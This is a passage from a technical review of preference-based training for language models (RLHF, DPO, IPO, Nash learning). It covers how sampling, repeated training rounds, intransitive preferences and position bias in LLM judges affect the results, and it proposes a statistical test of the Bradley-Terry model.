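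Labelers often agree unanimously on pairs where the wider population is split, which may be most pairs. If 80% of people prefer A, three labelers all choose A with probability 0.51, and five do so with probability 0.33. With one label per pair, as in most preference datasets, every pair looks unanimous. The KL penalty therefore loses its effect where data are scarce, which is where it is supposed to keep the policy close to the reference.

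The argument assumes that training can fit each pair separately. A neural network shares its parameters across prompts, so conflicting labels on similar pairs limit how far apart the scores can grow. Developers also stop training long before any score difference could become infinite.

Azar and colleagues think RLHF may be more robust than DPO in practice because its reward models are underfitted, partly because developers regularise them. The score differences therefore stay finite, and $\tau$ still affects the policy. A difference of 3 in A's favour multiplies the odds of A over B by about 20 at $\tau = 1$, but by only about 4.5 at $\tau = 2$. DPO has no separate reward model to underfit. Early stopping can serve the same purpose, as they acknowledge, but the policy then depends on when training stops as well as on $\tau$.

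They illustrated the problem with small simulated choice problems, without a language model. In one, the data contained one comparison for each pair of three actions, and action $a$ beat $b$ and $c$ while $b$ beat $c$. After 18,000 training steps, DPO gave nearly all the probability to $a$ at every $\tau$ they tried.

A larger simulation had 1,000 actions and 1,000 randomly chosen comparisons. There was no true preference among the actions, so the correct policy is uniform. Each action appears in two comparisons on average, so by chance about 230 actions would lose every comparison they are in. DPO pushed the probability of such actions down to as little as $e^{-57}$, and a larger $\tau$ did little to prevent this.

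Another of their experiments is hard to interpret. They report that DPO drives an action with no recorded wins to zero probability. But the dataset they print contains only one win for $a$ over $b$ and one for $b$ over $a$, so the third action never appears and the DPO loss doesn't depend on its parameter. The reported behaviour would make sense if that action had lost at least one comparison.

### IPO limits the gap but keeps the order

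IPO is the response of Azar and colleagues to this problem. They start from a general objective in which the policy's responses compete with responses from a fixed sampling distribution $\mu$:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi\big(p(y\succ y')\big)\big] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The function $\Psi$ determines how much a given preference probability is worth. If $\Psi$ is the log-odds and the Bradley-Terry model holds, the average equals the score of $y$ minus a constant, which gives RLHF again. Log-odds are unbounded, and this is what causes the trouble. IPO takes $\Psi(p)=p$ instead. Each response's score is then its average win rate against $\mu$, written $p(y\succ\mu)$, and the optimal policy is

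$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\left(\frac{p(y\succ\mu)}{\tau}\right).$$

Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so no preference can change the odds between two responses by more than a factor of $e^{1/\tau}$.

To train on recorded comparisons, let $h(y,y')$ be the log-ratio of policy to reference for $y$ minus the same log-ratio for $y'$. At the optimum, $h$ equals the difference between the two average win rates, divided by $\tau$. Nobody knows these win rates, but the individual labels can stand in for them if both responses are independent draws from $\mu$. Since $h$ is one term for $y$ minus one term for $y'$, a squared-error fit averages the labels over each response's opponents. Every record counts once in each order, with target $1/\tau$ for the winner over the loser and target 0 for the reverse. Combining the two gives the loss

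$$L_{\text{IPO}} = \left(h(y_w,y_l)-\frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2.$$

DPO always rewards a wider gap between the winner and the loser, whereas IPO penalises a gap beyond $1/(2\tau)$. With two responses, a uniform reference policy and a unanimous preference, IPO gives the winner a probability of 62% at $\tau=1$ and 99.3% at $\tau=0.1$, while DPO gives it 100% at both values. In the simulation with 1,000 equally good actions, IPO came close to the correct uniform policy at larger $\tau$. With 100 actions, IPO needed only a fraction of the comparisons DPO needed.

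In the example with the short answer, however, IPO still ranks response 2 first. With uniform sampling, the average win rates (counting a response against itself as one half) are 0.53, 0.63 and 0.33. At $\tau=0.1$, the policy gives the three responses probabilities of 26%, 71% and 4%.

This is much milder than RLHF's 98.8% because the two values of $\tau$ are on different scales. When a probability is near one half, its log-odds are about four times its distance from one half, so fitted scores spread about four times as widely as average win rates. RLHF with $\tau=0.44$ produces the same policy as IPO with $\tau=0.1$ to within 0.2 percentage points. IPO's advantage comes when preferences are nearly certain, or look nearly certain in the data.

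When both responses in each pair are drawn independently from the same $\mu$, the fitted Bradley-Terry scores rank responses by their average win rate, as they do when comparison frequencies are equal. IPO ranks responses by the same win rates. RLHF, DPO and IPO therefore put the responses in the same order relative to the reference policy, and IPO changes only the distances between them.

This conflicts with a further experiment by Azar and colleagues. Action 4 beats each of three other actions with probability 0.75, and action 1 beats action 2 with probability 0.99 but usually loses to the other two. They report that at $\tau=0.1$ IPO picks action 4 and DPO picks action 1, and they attribute the difference to the 0.99 probability. If all pairs are compared equally often, however, action 4's win probabilities sum to 2.25 and action 1's to 1.49, so action 4 also ranks first at the DPO optimum.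 The reported difference must have another cause, such as incomplete training or a small or uneven sample.

### The sampled responses help to decide the winner

A response's average win rate depends on which responses it is compared with. In the example, response 1 has a higher average win rate than response 2 if response 3 makes up less than one ninth of the sampled responses. Developers who sampled flawed answers this rarely would therefore get a policy that favours response 1.

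Chen, He and colleagues (2026) proved in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that the DPO optimum is the same for every sampling distribution if and only if the preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model. To prove the "only if" part, they concentrate the sampling on one pair at a time. Training then matches that pair's true preference probability, so an optimum that never changes must match the probabilities of all pairs at once.

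Chen and colleagues proved that IPO preserves the preference order under every sampling distribution if the preferences satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, because the better of two responses then does at least as well against every opponent. Without strong transitivity, for any sampling distribution chosen in advance, there are preferences where one response beats all others head to head but doesn't come first in the IPO policy.

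If developers can adapt the sampling to the preferences, they can always rank a head-to-head winner first by using that winner as the opponent in nearly all comparisons. Its average win rate is then close to one half, while every other response averages less because it loses to the winner more than half the time. This requires knowing roughly which response wins. Chen and colleagues suggest estimating that from earlier comparisons but leave the method to future work.

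For some transitive preferences, no sampling distribution produces the correct full ranking. Chen and colleagues state this result, although the example in their proof doesn't establish it. With four responses, ranking 1 above 2 may require that most opponents come from responses 1 and 2, while ranking 3 above 4 requires that most come from 3 and 4, and no distribution can do both.

Sampling also affects the size of the gaps. Suppose most possible responses are very poor and a few are good. Each good response almost always beats a very poor one, so comparisons with very poor responses hardly distinguish between the good ones. Sampling more of the good responses reveals their differences. Chen and colleagues proved that, under conditions of this kind, sampling higher-ranked responses more often widens the gaps between the good ones in the IPO policy. The policy then distinguishes better between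 good responses, but its responses become less varied.

### Repeated rounds can oscillate or collapse

Developers often repeat the process, with the latest policy supplying new responses for comparison and sometimes becoming the new reference. Chen and colleagues model this with two parameters. The weight of the latest policy in the reference is $\alpha$, and its share of the sampled responses is $\lambda$. One round of IPO is then

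$$\log\pi_{t+1}(y)=\alpha\log\pi_t(y)+(1-\alpha)\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)+\frac{p(y\succ\mu_t)}{\tau}+\text{constant},$$

where $\mu_t$ mixes the latest policy with a fixed distribution. If the rounds settle down and $\alpha$ is below 1, the first two terms combine, and the result is the IPO optimum with $(1-\alpha)\tau$ in place of $\tau$. With $\alpha=0.9$ and $\tau=1$, for instance, the penalty is as weak in the long run as $\tau=0.1$ would be in a single round.

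When preferences form a cycle, the rounds may never settle. A policy that mostly writes A supplies mostly A as the opponent, so the next round favours whatever beats A, and so on around the cycle. Suppose three responses beat each other in a circle with probability $\tfrac12+a$, and both the original reference policy and the fixed sampling distribution are uniform. A policy that starts exactly uniform then stays uniform. But Chen and colleagues proved that IPO oscillates from any other starting policy close to uniform if

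$$\alpha^2+\frac{a^2\lambda^2}{3\tau^2}>1.$$

For DPO the second term is 16 times as large, because the fourfold difference in scale is squared. For a cycle at 2/3 with a fixed reference and all responses from the latest policy, IPO oscillates when $\tau$ is below 0.096 and DPO when it is below 0.385. If the latest policy fully replaces the reference each time ($\alpha=1$), any use of its responses makes the process unstable. The paper also gives a condition that guarantees convergence for any preferences. In this example, the condition requires $\tau$ above 0.144 for IPO.

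Strongly transitive preferences, in contrast, can lead to collapse onto one response. Chen and colleagues proved that with $\alpha=1$ and strictly ordered preferences, the policy eventually writes only the top response. With $\alpha$ below 1, it keeps some variety, but the top response's share can come arbitrarily close to 100%. They write that a more diverse reference model cannot fundamentally prevent this because its influence fades over the rounds, but that is true only for $\alpha=1$. With $\alpha$ below 1, the reference policy remains in the final formula, although with a weaker penalty. The policy also collapses onto the best response, so it loses variety rather than quality.

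Repeated rounds of optimisation can even correct an error. In the example with the short answer, suppose each round uses the latest policy as the reference and samples all the responses from it, with IPO's $\tau$ set to 0.1. The first round favours response 2, as before. But the flawed response 3 now makes up only 4% of the samples, well below one ninth, so response 1 starts to gain. It overtakes response 2 in the fourth round and eventually takes all the probability.

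Chen and colleagues tested the theory on preferences they built from HelpSteer, an NVIDIA dataset in which people rated responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They took four responses to each of 7,497 prompts. For each pair of responses, they picked one of the five attributes at random and passed the difference in ratings through the sigmoid. This yielded 4,924 strongly transitive sets of preferences and 118 with cycles. They ran 3,000 rounds of the update on each set.

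In the cyclic sets, oscillation grew on average as $\alpha$ or $\lambda/\tau$ increased, though it varied widely between sets. In the strongly transitive sets, higher values brought the policies close to a single response. DPO broadly followed the same pattern, but $\alpha$ had little effect on its oscillations. In separate tests of $\lambda$, more sampling from the latest policy slightly increased the final variety on average for both methods, contrary to the paper's general warning about such sampling.

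These experiments confirm how the equations behave on less tidy preferences, but the researchers didn't train any language model. The cycles arise because the deciding attribute changes at random from pair to pair, so their frequency is weak evidence of how often people's preferences are cyclic. The experiments also left out about 2,450 sets that were neither cyclic nor strongly transitive. Those are the sets in which a single round could put transitive preferences in the wrong order, as in the example with the short answer.

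### Nash learning replaces the fixed opponent

If the winner depends on the opponents, one remedy is to look for a policy that does well against every opponent. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) credits Wang and colleagues with first considering this objective. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, developed it for language models. They train a joint classifier and seek the policy

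$$\pi^*=\arg\max_\pi\,\min_{\pi'}\;p(\pi\succ\pi'),$$

where $p(\pi\succ\pi')$ is the probability that a response from $\pi$ beats one from $\pi'$. This is a game between two players who each choose a policy, and the solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by switching. No policy beats the solution more than half the time.

In the example, the solution is to always write response 1, because it beats both of the others. In a symmetric cycle, the solution is to write each response a third of the time.

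Munos and colleagues also subtract a KL penalty for each player, which makes the equilibrium unique. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies the result as a quantal response equilibrium, a concept from economics in which better options are likelier but not certain. It satisfies the IPO formula with the policy itself as the sampling distribution:

$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp\left(\frac{p(y\succ\pi)}{\tau}\right).$$

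The table compares the optimal policies for the example, with a uniform reference policy and $\tau=0.1$ throughout. RLHF's $\tau$ is on a different scale, so its policy is more extreme than it would be under an equally strong penalty.

| Policy | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Wins against the reference policy | Wins against response 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | 1.2% | 98.8% | under 0.001% | 63% | 45% |
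| IPO | 26% | 71% | 4% | 60% | 46% |
| Nash with KL penalty | 54% | 41% | 5% | 56% | 48% |
| Always response 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 53% | 50% |

The last two columns show that the best response depends on the objective. Response 2 does best against the reference policy's mixture, which includes the flawed response a third of the time, while response 1 does best against a strong competitor. A developer who only wants to improve on the current model could reasonably choose response 2, and for that purpose ranking it above response 1 isn't an error. The Bradley-Terry classifier is still wrong to predict that most people prefer response 2 to response 1.

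The KL penalty can also restore the old order. When $\tau$ is above about 0.18, the regularised equilibrium gives response 3 a probability of more than one ninth, and response 2 again ranks above response 1.

Munos and colleagues argue that their solution, the Nash policy, represents diverse preferences better and is less sensitive to small changes in the population. In their example, three groups of nearly equal size have preferences that together form a cycle. Maximising the fitted score selects a single response, which changes when the group sizes shift slightly, whereas the Nash policy gives each response a probability close to a third. But this comparison leaves out RLHF's KL penalty, and the instability appears only when that penalty is very weak. With groups of 32.3%, 33.8% and 33.8%, a uniform reference policy and $\tau=0.1$, the RLHF policy gives the responses probabilities of 37%,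 30% and 33%.

In another of their examples, the preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Three responses have scores of 0, $\log 9$ and $\log 2$, and every allowed policy must write the first response twice as often as the second. The policy with the highest average score, 0.73, writes only the first two responses. Always writing the third gives an average score of 0.69 but beats that policy in 50.5% of comparisons. A very high score raises the average more than it raises the chance of winning, so maximising the average may not produce the policy that people prefer most often, even when the scores are correct.

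A joint classifier also depends less on how the developers sampled the training pairs. With unlimited data and enough capacity, it learns the true preference probability for every pair in the training data, however rare. With limited data, it is still less accurate on rare pairs, as Munos and colleagues acknowledge. The objective does not protect against the classifier's mistakes, so if the classifier is wrong about responses 1 and 2, the equilibrium may be wrong too.

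Finding the equilibrium takes more work than maximising a score. Each training step needs a response from the current policy, a second response from an opponent, and a comparison of the two. Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, uses as the opponent a mixture of the current policy and the reference policy, so developers don't have to store many past versions. With a suitable schedule of step sizes, the policy after $T$ steps satisfies

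$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau\,\|\,\pi_T)\le\frac{8}{\tau^2(T+1)},$$

where $\pi^*_\tau$ is the regularised equilibrium. The final policy converges even when preferences are cyclic, so the method avoids the oscillations of repeated IPO. At $\tau=0.1$, though, the bound takes about 80,000 steps to fall to 0.01, and it applies to policies that store a separate probability for every response. For neural networks there is no such guarantee. Munos and colleagues tested versions for neural networks on summarisation, but they say that the experiments were not meant to show that the approach is superior to RLHF.

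## Observed violations in human and language-model judgments

People's choices can violate the Bradley-Terry model badly, at least in experiments that psychologists designed to produce violations. Little is known about how often this happens when people compare language-model responses. Published cycle rates for language-model judges mostly lie between 5% and 15%, but these figures are hard to interpret because chance alone can produce more cycles than that, and preferences without any cycle can still violate additivity.

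### Tversky's gambles and applicants

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, asked Harvard students to choose between five gambles, two at a time. Gamble a paid $5.00 with probability 7/24. Each step from a to e lowered the prize by 25 cents and raised the probability of winning by 1/24, so gamble e paid $4.00 with probability 11/24. The cards gave the prize as a number but showed the probability only as a sector of a disc. Tversky expected some students to overlook the small difference in probability between neighbouring gambles and choose the larger prize, but to notice the difference between a and e and choose e for its better odds.

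Eight of 18 students showed signs of this pattern in a preliminary session. Over five weeks, each of the eight then chose 20 times between every pair. The first student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%. Under the addition rule, this student should have chosen a over e more than 99% of the time, but did so only 15% of the time. Six of the eight students violated weak stochastic transitivity, and the violation was statistically significant for five of them by Tversky's test.

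In a second experiment, students chose between fictional college applicants with ratings for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Tversky selected 15 of 36 students and tailored the applicants to the difference in ability that each student seemed to treat as negligible. About 30.7% of the triples were intransitive, compared with the 19.9% expected if preferences were transitive and choices somewhat random. None of the students had noticed that their choices were intransitive, and a few emphatically denied that they could be.

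Both experiments rely on a decision rule in which one criterion decides unless the options are close on it, in which case another does. A labeler could easily judge responses this way, picking the more accurate one when the difference in accuracy is obvious and the better written one otherwise. Tversky also proved a more general result about people who compare two options criterion by criterion, turn each difference into an advantage or disadvantage, and add these up. With three or more criteria, their preferences are guaranteed to be transitive only if every advantage is proportional to the underlying difference.

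The experiments show that cycles are possible, but Tversky did not set out to measure how common they are. The results also depended on how far apart the gambles' probabilities were. Among 36 other students, 13 showed the expected pattern with the original gambles, but only 6 did with the wider spacing.

### Inconsistent people or changing rankings?

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argue that most reported violations are compatible with transitive preferences that vary over time. In their example, a professor always meets a student at whichever of two places is closer to that day's classroom. The professor's ranking of the possible places is transitive on any one day. But the classroom changes, and over a term the professor chooses A over B, B over C and C over A two thirds of the time each, which is Condorcet's paradox within one person.

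If every choice comes from some ranking, the choice probabilities must satisfy the triangle inequality

$$p_{AB} + p_{BC} - p_{AC} \le 1$$

for any three options. With up to five options, this condition is also sufficient. It rules out some cycles. In the earlier example of explanations for a six-year-old, the third possible truth had probabilities of 0.99, 0.60 and 0.30, and the left-hand side is then 1.29. No population of people with consistent rankings could produce that cycle, so some people's choices must depend on which two responses they see together.

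Regenwetter and colleagues tested Tversky's gamble data against the triangle inequalities and found a significant violation for only one of the eight participants. They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, again with 20 choices per pair, and added two further sets of gambles. Only one student violated the inequalities significantly, in two of the three sets. About three of the 54 tests (18 students, three sets of gambles) would reach significance by chance. They also reanalysed 107 datasets that pooled the choices of many people, and only four showed a significant violation.

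This defends people's consistency, but the Bradley-Terry model needs more than consistent people. Every set of Bradley-Terry preferences satisfies the triangle inequalities, whereas a mixture of rankings can easily violate additivity, as pooled annotators do. Tversky's data illustrate the difference. For the first participant, the log-odds around the loop from a to e and back sum to 7.7, with a standard error of about 1.3, whereas the Bradley-Terry model requires a sum of zero. Yet the same student's choices do not differ significantly from a mixture of rankings (p = 0.34). For six of the eight participants, the sum is more than three standard errors from zero. (This assumes independent choices and adds half a vote to each side of any unanimous pair.)

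Researchers still disagree about whether individuals have intransitive preferences. According to *Risky decision making*, transitive models can also explain several later reports of cycles. In *Predictably intransitive preferences*, Butler and Pogrebna (2018) designed sets of three lotteries around a mathematical paradox: the first will probably pay more than the second, the second more than the third, and the third more than the first. They report that cycles can be the most common pattern of choice over such lotteries, even after allowing for transitive preferences with noise.

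### How many cycles noise produces

Many measurements of cycles use one verdict per pair, which can produce cycles even when preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Suppose people prefer A to B with probability 0.60 and B to C with probability 0.60. Under the model, they prefer A to C with probability 0.69. Three independent votes, one per pair, then form the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A with probability 0.60 × 0.60 × 0.31, or 11%, and the opposite cycle with probability 0.40 × 0.40 × 0.69, also 11%. The total probability of a cycle is therefore 22%.

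The two directions are equally likely because the logarithm of their ratio is the curl:

$$\log\frac{p_{AB}\,p_{BC}\,p_{CA}}{p_{BA}\,p_{CB}\,p_{AC}} = \ell_{AB}+\ell_{BC}+\ell_{CA} = \mathrm{curl}(A,B,C).$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model the curl is zero, so cycles must be equally common in both directions. The total rate of cycles can't exceed 25%, which is the rate when a coin toss decides each of the three comparisons.

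| A over B, B over C, A over C | Fits Bradley-Terry | Curl | Cycles | A over B over C over A | Opposite direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | yes | 0 | 25% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 0.60, 0.60, 0.69 | yes | 0 | 22% | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| 0.80, 0.80, 0.94 | yes | 0 | 7.5% | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 | no | 2.20 | 9.0% | 8.1% | 0.9% |
| 0.55, 0.95, 0.55 | no | 2.94 | 24.8% | 23.5% | 1.2% |
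| 0.67, 0.67, 0.33 | no | 2.08 | 33% | 29.6% | 3.7% |

The fifth row is the earlier example of one short answer (A) and two long ones. It has about as many cycles as coin tossing, so the cycle rate alone would not reveal that these preferences violate additivity. The direction of the cycles would reveal it, because one direction is 19 times as common as the other. Tversky argued similarly that random errors would not make all the violations run in the predicted direction.

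Taking the majority of many votes removes the cycles that come from noise, but a few votes are not enough. In the second row, the majority of three independent votes per pair still produces a cycle 19% of the time. Majority votes also hide violations of additivity. A judge that prefers A to B, B to C and A to C with probability 0.90 each will almost never show a cycle after many votes. But additivity would require a probability of 0.988 for A over C, and this judge's curl is slightly larger than that of the true cycle in the last row.

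In the replication by Regenwetter and colleagues, the number of cyclic triples revealed little about whether a dataset significantly violated the triangle inequalities. They combined each student's choices into 200 triples per set of gambles. The two datasets with significant violations had 29 and 46 cyclic triples, while the others had anywhere from 0 to 55.

### Human comparisons of language-model responses

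Few studies have directly measured how often people's comparisons of language-model responses form cycles. Measuring this requires labels for all three pairs in a triple of responses, but many preference datasets have only one pair for each prompt, and others take their pairs from rankings, which cannot contain a cycle.

*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) assembled 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to questions, but tested transitivity only for language-model judges. Most of the human labels come from the scores of answers on Reddit and Stack Exchange, so these labels, like WorldPM's training labels, cannot form a cycle. Other evidence is even less direct. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) constructed its cyclic data by switching between rating criteria, and the real-world example that Liu and colleagues cite is a 2001 study of voters.

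If researchers measured a cycle rate for human labelers, they would need to compare it with a noise baseline. The labelers for InstructGPT agreed with each other about 73% of the time. A triple with preferences of 0.78, 0.78 and 0.93 would have the same average agreement and fit the Bradley-Terry model, but it would still produce a cycle 9% of the time if a different labeler judged each pair.

### Language-model judges

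More figures exist for language models, which now supply many of the labels in preference data. Jahan and colleagues asked three models which of two answers people would prefer, prompting each model three times per pair and taking the majority verdict. The rate of cycles was 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4-Scout and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5-flash.

*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) reports intransitive judgments in 10.8% of samples for Llama-3-8B and 7.6% for Llama-3-70B. When the models judged only how well the responses followed instructions, the rates were 8.5% and 6.0%. The paper names UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2 as the datasets for this test but gives results only for UltraFeedback.

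The two sets of figures aren't comparable, because random choices would give a different violation rate in each study, depending on what the researchers counted. Jahan and colleagues treat a triple as untestable if, for example, B beats both A and C, because comparing A with C then can't create a cycle. If they excluded every triple in which the first two comparisons rule out a cycle, random choices would give a rate of 50% instead of 25%. UltraFeedback has four responses per prompt, so if each sample in Tripathi and colleagues' study is a whole prompt, random choices would produce at least one cycle in 62.5% of samples. Their definition could also count a tie between A and C as a violation.

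The frequency of cycles also depends on the mix of responses. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) notes that cycles are ubiquitous when the alternatives are nearly equal. Judges rarely avoid them by declaring a tie. In another experiment by Tripathi and colleagues, the responses in each pair followed their instructions equally well. Four judges gave both responses the same score in 85% to 93% of cases when scoring them separately, but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of direct comparisons. When judges pick a winner from such a pair, they must rely on style or chance, and chance produces cycles. Jahan and colleagues' ranking of judges may therefore partly reflect how decisive each model is.

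### Position bias

Many judges favour a response because it comes first or last. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured how often a judge's verdict on 1,120 pairs of answers did not reverse when the answers swapped places. The rate was 76.2% for Llama3-8B, 44.4% for Qwen3-4B and 25.3% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite.

Position bias can produce almost any cycle rate. Suppose a judge always picks the response it sees first. If researchers show it the pairs as A–B, B–C and C–A, it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, which is a cycle. If they show the last pair as A–C instead, it prefers A to C and there is never a cycle. If the order within each pair is random, the cycle rate is 25%. Repeating a comparison doesn't help unless the order changes.

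A milder bias also creates curl even when the judge's underlying preferences have none. Suppose a judge's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, except that the first response always gets an extra $\alpha$ in log-odds. The sum around the triangle is then $3\alpha$ in the first arrangement and $\alpha$ in the second. Averaging the log-odds over both orders of each pair removes the bias exactly.

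Jahan and colleagues don't describe balancing the order of the answers in their transitivity test. In a separate test on pairs with human labels, swapping the answers lowered accuracy by 2.0 percentage points for Gemini and 1.7 for Llama, and raised it by 0.5 for GPT-4o. Gemini, which had the most cycles, was also the most sensitive to order, but three models are too few to establish a pattern. Tripathi and colleagues did vary the order in their test.

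*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) gives the clearest evidence that position matters. Among triples in which every verdict survived a swap of positions, at most 1.7% were cycles, and four of the eight test conditions had none. The samples were small, so zero cycles among 117 triples is compatible with a true rate of about 2.5%.

However, the filter also removes close pairs, which are the most likely to produce cycles by chance. With independent votes on the triple with preferences of 0.60, 0.60 and 0.69, keeping only pairs with two matching verdicts lowers the cycle rate from 22% to 16%, even without position bias. The low figure therefore shows that clear verdicts seldom form cycles, but not that position bias causes all the other cycles.

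### Do more capable models produce fewer cycles?

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, studied 20 models from ten providers. The models chose between two tasks and then had to begin the one they chose, so the results concern preferences over tasks, not judgments of responses. In one experiment, the tasks were 200 Quora-style questions, which formed 900 pairs. The share of triples with a cycle fell as general capability rose, with a correlation of −0.67.

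Position bias accounts for some of this. It was strongest in Llama 3.3 70B, whose odds of choosing a work task rose by a factor of 257 when the task came first. After Wang and colleagues removed the six models with a strong bias on the Quora questions, the correlation weakened to −0.60, which was still significant, but the corresponding rank correlation no longer was. For work tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of occupational tasks, removing the biased models left a correlation of −0.25, which was not significant. Wang and colleagues consider the unfiltered results more representative, because choices that form a cycle are incoherent whatever the cause. That is reasonable for measuring how coherently a model behaves, but testing whether a score per item can represent its preferences requires removing position bias.

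More capable models may also produce fewer cycles because their preferences are stronger. Wang and colleagues found that preference strength rose with capability. In the table above, raising both preference probabilities from 0.60 to 0.80 cuts the cycle rate from 22% to 7.5%, although the preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly in both cases. Fewer cycles therefore don't show that the preferences of more capable models are closer to additive.

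### Several rankings in one model

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) uses a test with a noise baseline. Seven open-weight models compared 50 items in each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, whom a self-driving car should sacrifice, which city is larger and which isotope has the longer half-life. Each model judged every pair repeatedly, in both orders and with four versions of the prompt.

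They measured violations of strong stochastic transitivity, which every model based on score differences must satisfy. For three items ranked by average win rate, the violation is the amount by which the probability of choosing the first over the third falls below the larger of two probabilities, that of choosing the first over the second and that of choosing the second over the third. To allow for noise, they fitted the best increasing curve for predicting choice probabilities from differences in average win rate, and simulated votes from it. In nearly all cases the language models' violations were significantly larger than the simulated ones. For instance, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

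The excess was often small. With the prompt and order fixed, the typical average excess ranged from 0.0002 for one model on city populations to 0.09 for another on the self-driving car dilemmas. On jokes, the task closest to judging text quality, it was between 0.01 and 0.06.

Fixing the order of the items doesn't remove position bias, although Chawla and colleagues present their tests with fixed prompt and order as evidence against it. The item with the lower number in the dataset always came first in half of these tests, which adds $\alpha$ to the sum around a triangle, and always came second in the other half, which subtracts $\alpha$. The main analysis guards against a constant position bias by pooling both orders, but it also pools the four prompts, and preferences that differ between prompts can violate transitivity when combined. A test with one prompt and both orders would deal with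 both problems.

They explain the violations by proposing that a model's choices come from several internally consistent rankings. They fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley-Terry models, each with its own scores and its own share of random choices. In most cases, the mixture predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single Bradley-Terry model. The rankings sometimes have a natural interpretation. In human answers to the self-driving car dilemmas, the largest component (59%) tends to protect children and pregnant women, while another (26%) tends to protect doctors and executives at their expense. On factual questions, the components look more like confusion. For example, DeepSeek-R1 14B ranks Denver the third-largest city in two components and 41st in the main one.

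The mixture can't explain all the violations. For Gemma 3 12B, the fit needed only one ranking for jokes, cities and half-lives, yet the model violated strong transitivity in all three tasks in the fixed-order tests. Position bias or choices that depend on the particular pair could account for some of those violations.

### A better test

A direct test of the Bradley-Terry model needs repeated votes on all three pairs of a triple, with half the votes in each order. For each pair, one computes the log-odds separately for the two orders and averages them. Averaging the votes first would not remove position bias exactly, because log-odds are not linear in the votes. The estimated curl is then the sum

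$$\hat c = \hat\ell_{AB} + \hat\ell_{BC} + \hat\ell_{CA}.$$

With $n$ votes per pair and little position bias, its standard error is about

$$\sqrt{\sum_{\text{pairs}} \frac{1}{n\,\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}}.$$

For any three items A, B and C, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that the log-odds of preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A sum to zero. A sum several standard errors from zero is therefore evidence against the model, whether or not the majority preferences form a cycle. Adding half a vote to each side avoids the infinite log-odds that unanimous votes would give.

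About 25 votes per pair give an 80% chance of detecting the cycle at 2/3 at the usual 5% significance level. The example with the short answer takes about the same number. Preferences of 0.70 for all three pairs have a curl of only 0.85, so detecting it takes about 160 votes per pair. With many triples, fewer votes per triple can be enough. The average of the squared estimated sums overstates triangle-curl by roughly the average squared standard error, which one can subtract.

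Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026), in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, offer a fuller method that estimates the scores and the curl together and gives the probability that the preferences satisfy weak, moderate or strong stochastic transitivity. They applied it to animal dominance data, but it needs only win counts for each pair.

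The test can take little compute when a language-model judge answers without reasoning first. Tripathi and colleagues read the probabilities of the possible verdicts directly from open-weight models, with each pair shown in both orders. Six such calls give the curl of a triple without sampling. Testing a judge that reasons before answering requires repeated samples, because its verdict can change with the reasoning.

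Human votes are more expensive, and a single triple requires 75 comparisons at 25 votes per pair. People may also remember their earlier choices, which is why Tversky mixed in irrelevant gambles. Using a different labeler for each vote avoids the memory problem, but the test then measures the pooled preferences that a classifier learns to predict rather than one person's preferences.

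## Training experiments with a known correct answer

To show that preference optimisation has gone wrong, researchers need to know the correct result. Most experiments of this kind take their preference labels from a scoring function or an answer key, so the labels cannot form a cycle. Policies trained on these labels still go wrong, so much of the damage has causes other than cyclic preferences, which no scores can fit.

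### A policy with too few parameters

DPO and RLHF have the same optimum if the policy can assign any probabilities to responses. A language model can't, because it has far fewer parameters than there are possible prompts and responses. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, studied how this affects DPO when preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly. DPO's scores are log-ratios of the policy to the reference policy, so restricting the policy also restricts the scores. DPO finds the KL projection of the true preferences onto the scores that the policy can produce, and the result depends on how often each pair was compared.

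Their example has three responses with true scores of 2, 1 and 0. The policy has a single parameter, $\theta$, and gives the best, middle and worst responses probabilities proportional to $e^{-\theta}$, $e^{\theta}$ and 1. It starts at $\theta=0$, where all three are equally likely and the average reward is 1. DPO's implicit scores for the three responses are $-\tau\theta$, $\tau\theta$ and 0, so the worst response always scores halfway between the other two, and no value of $\theta$ matches the true scores.

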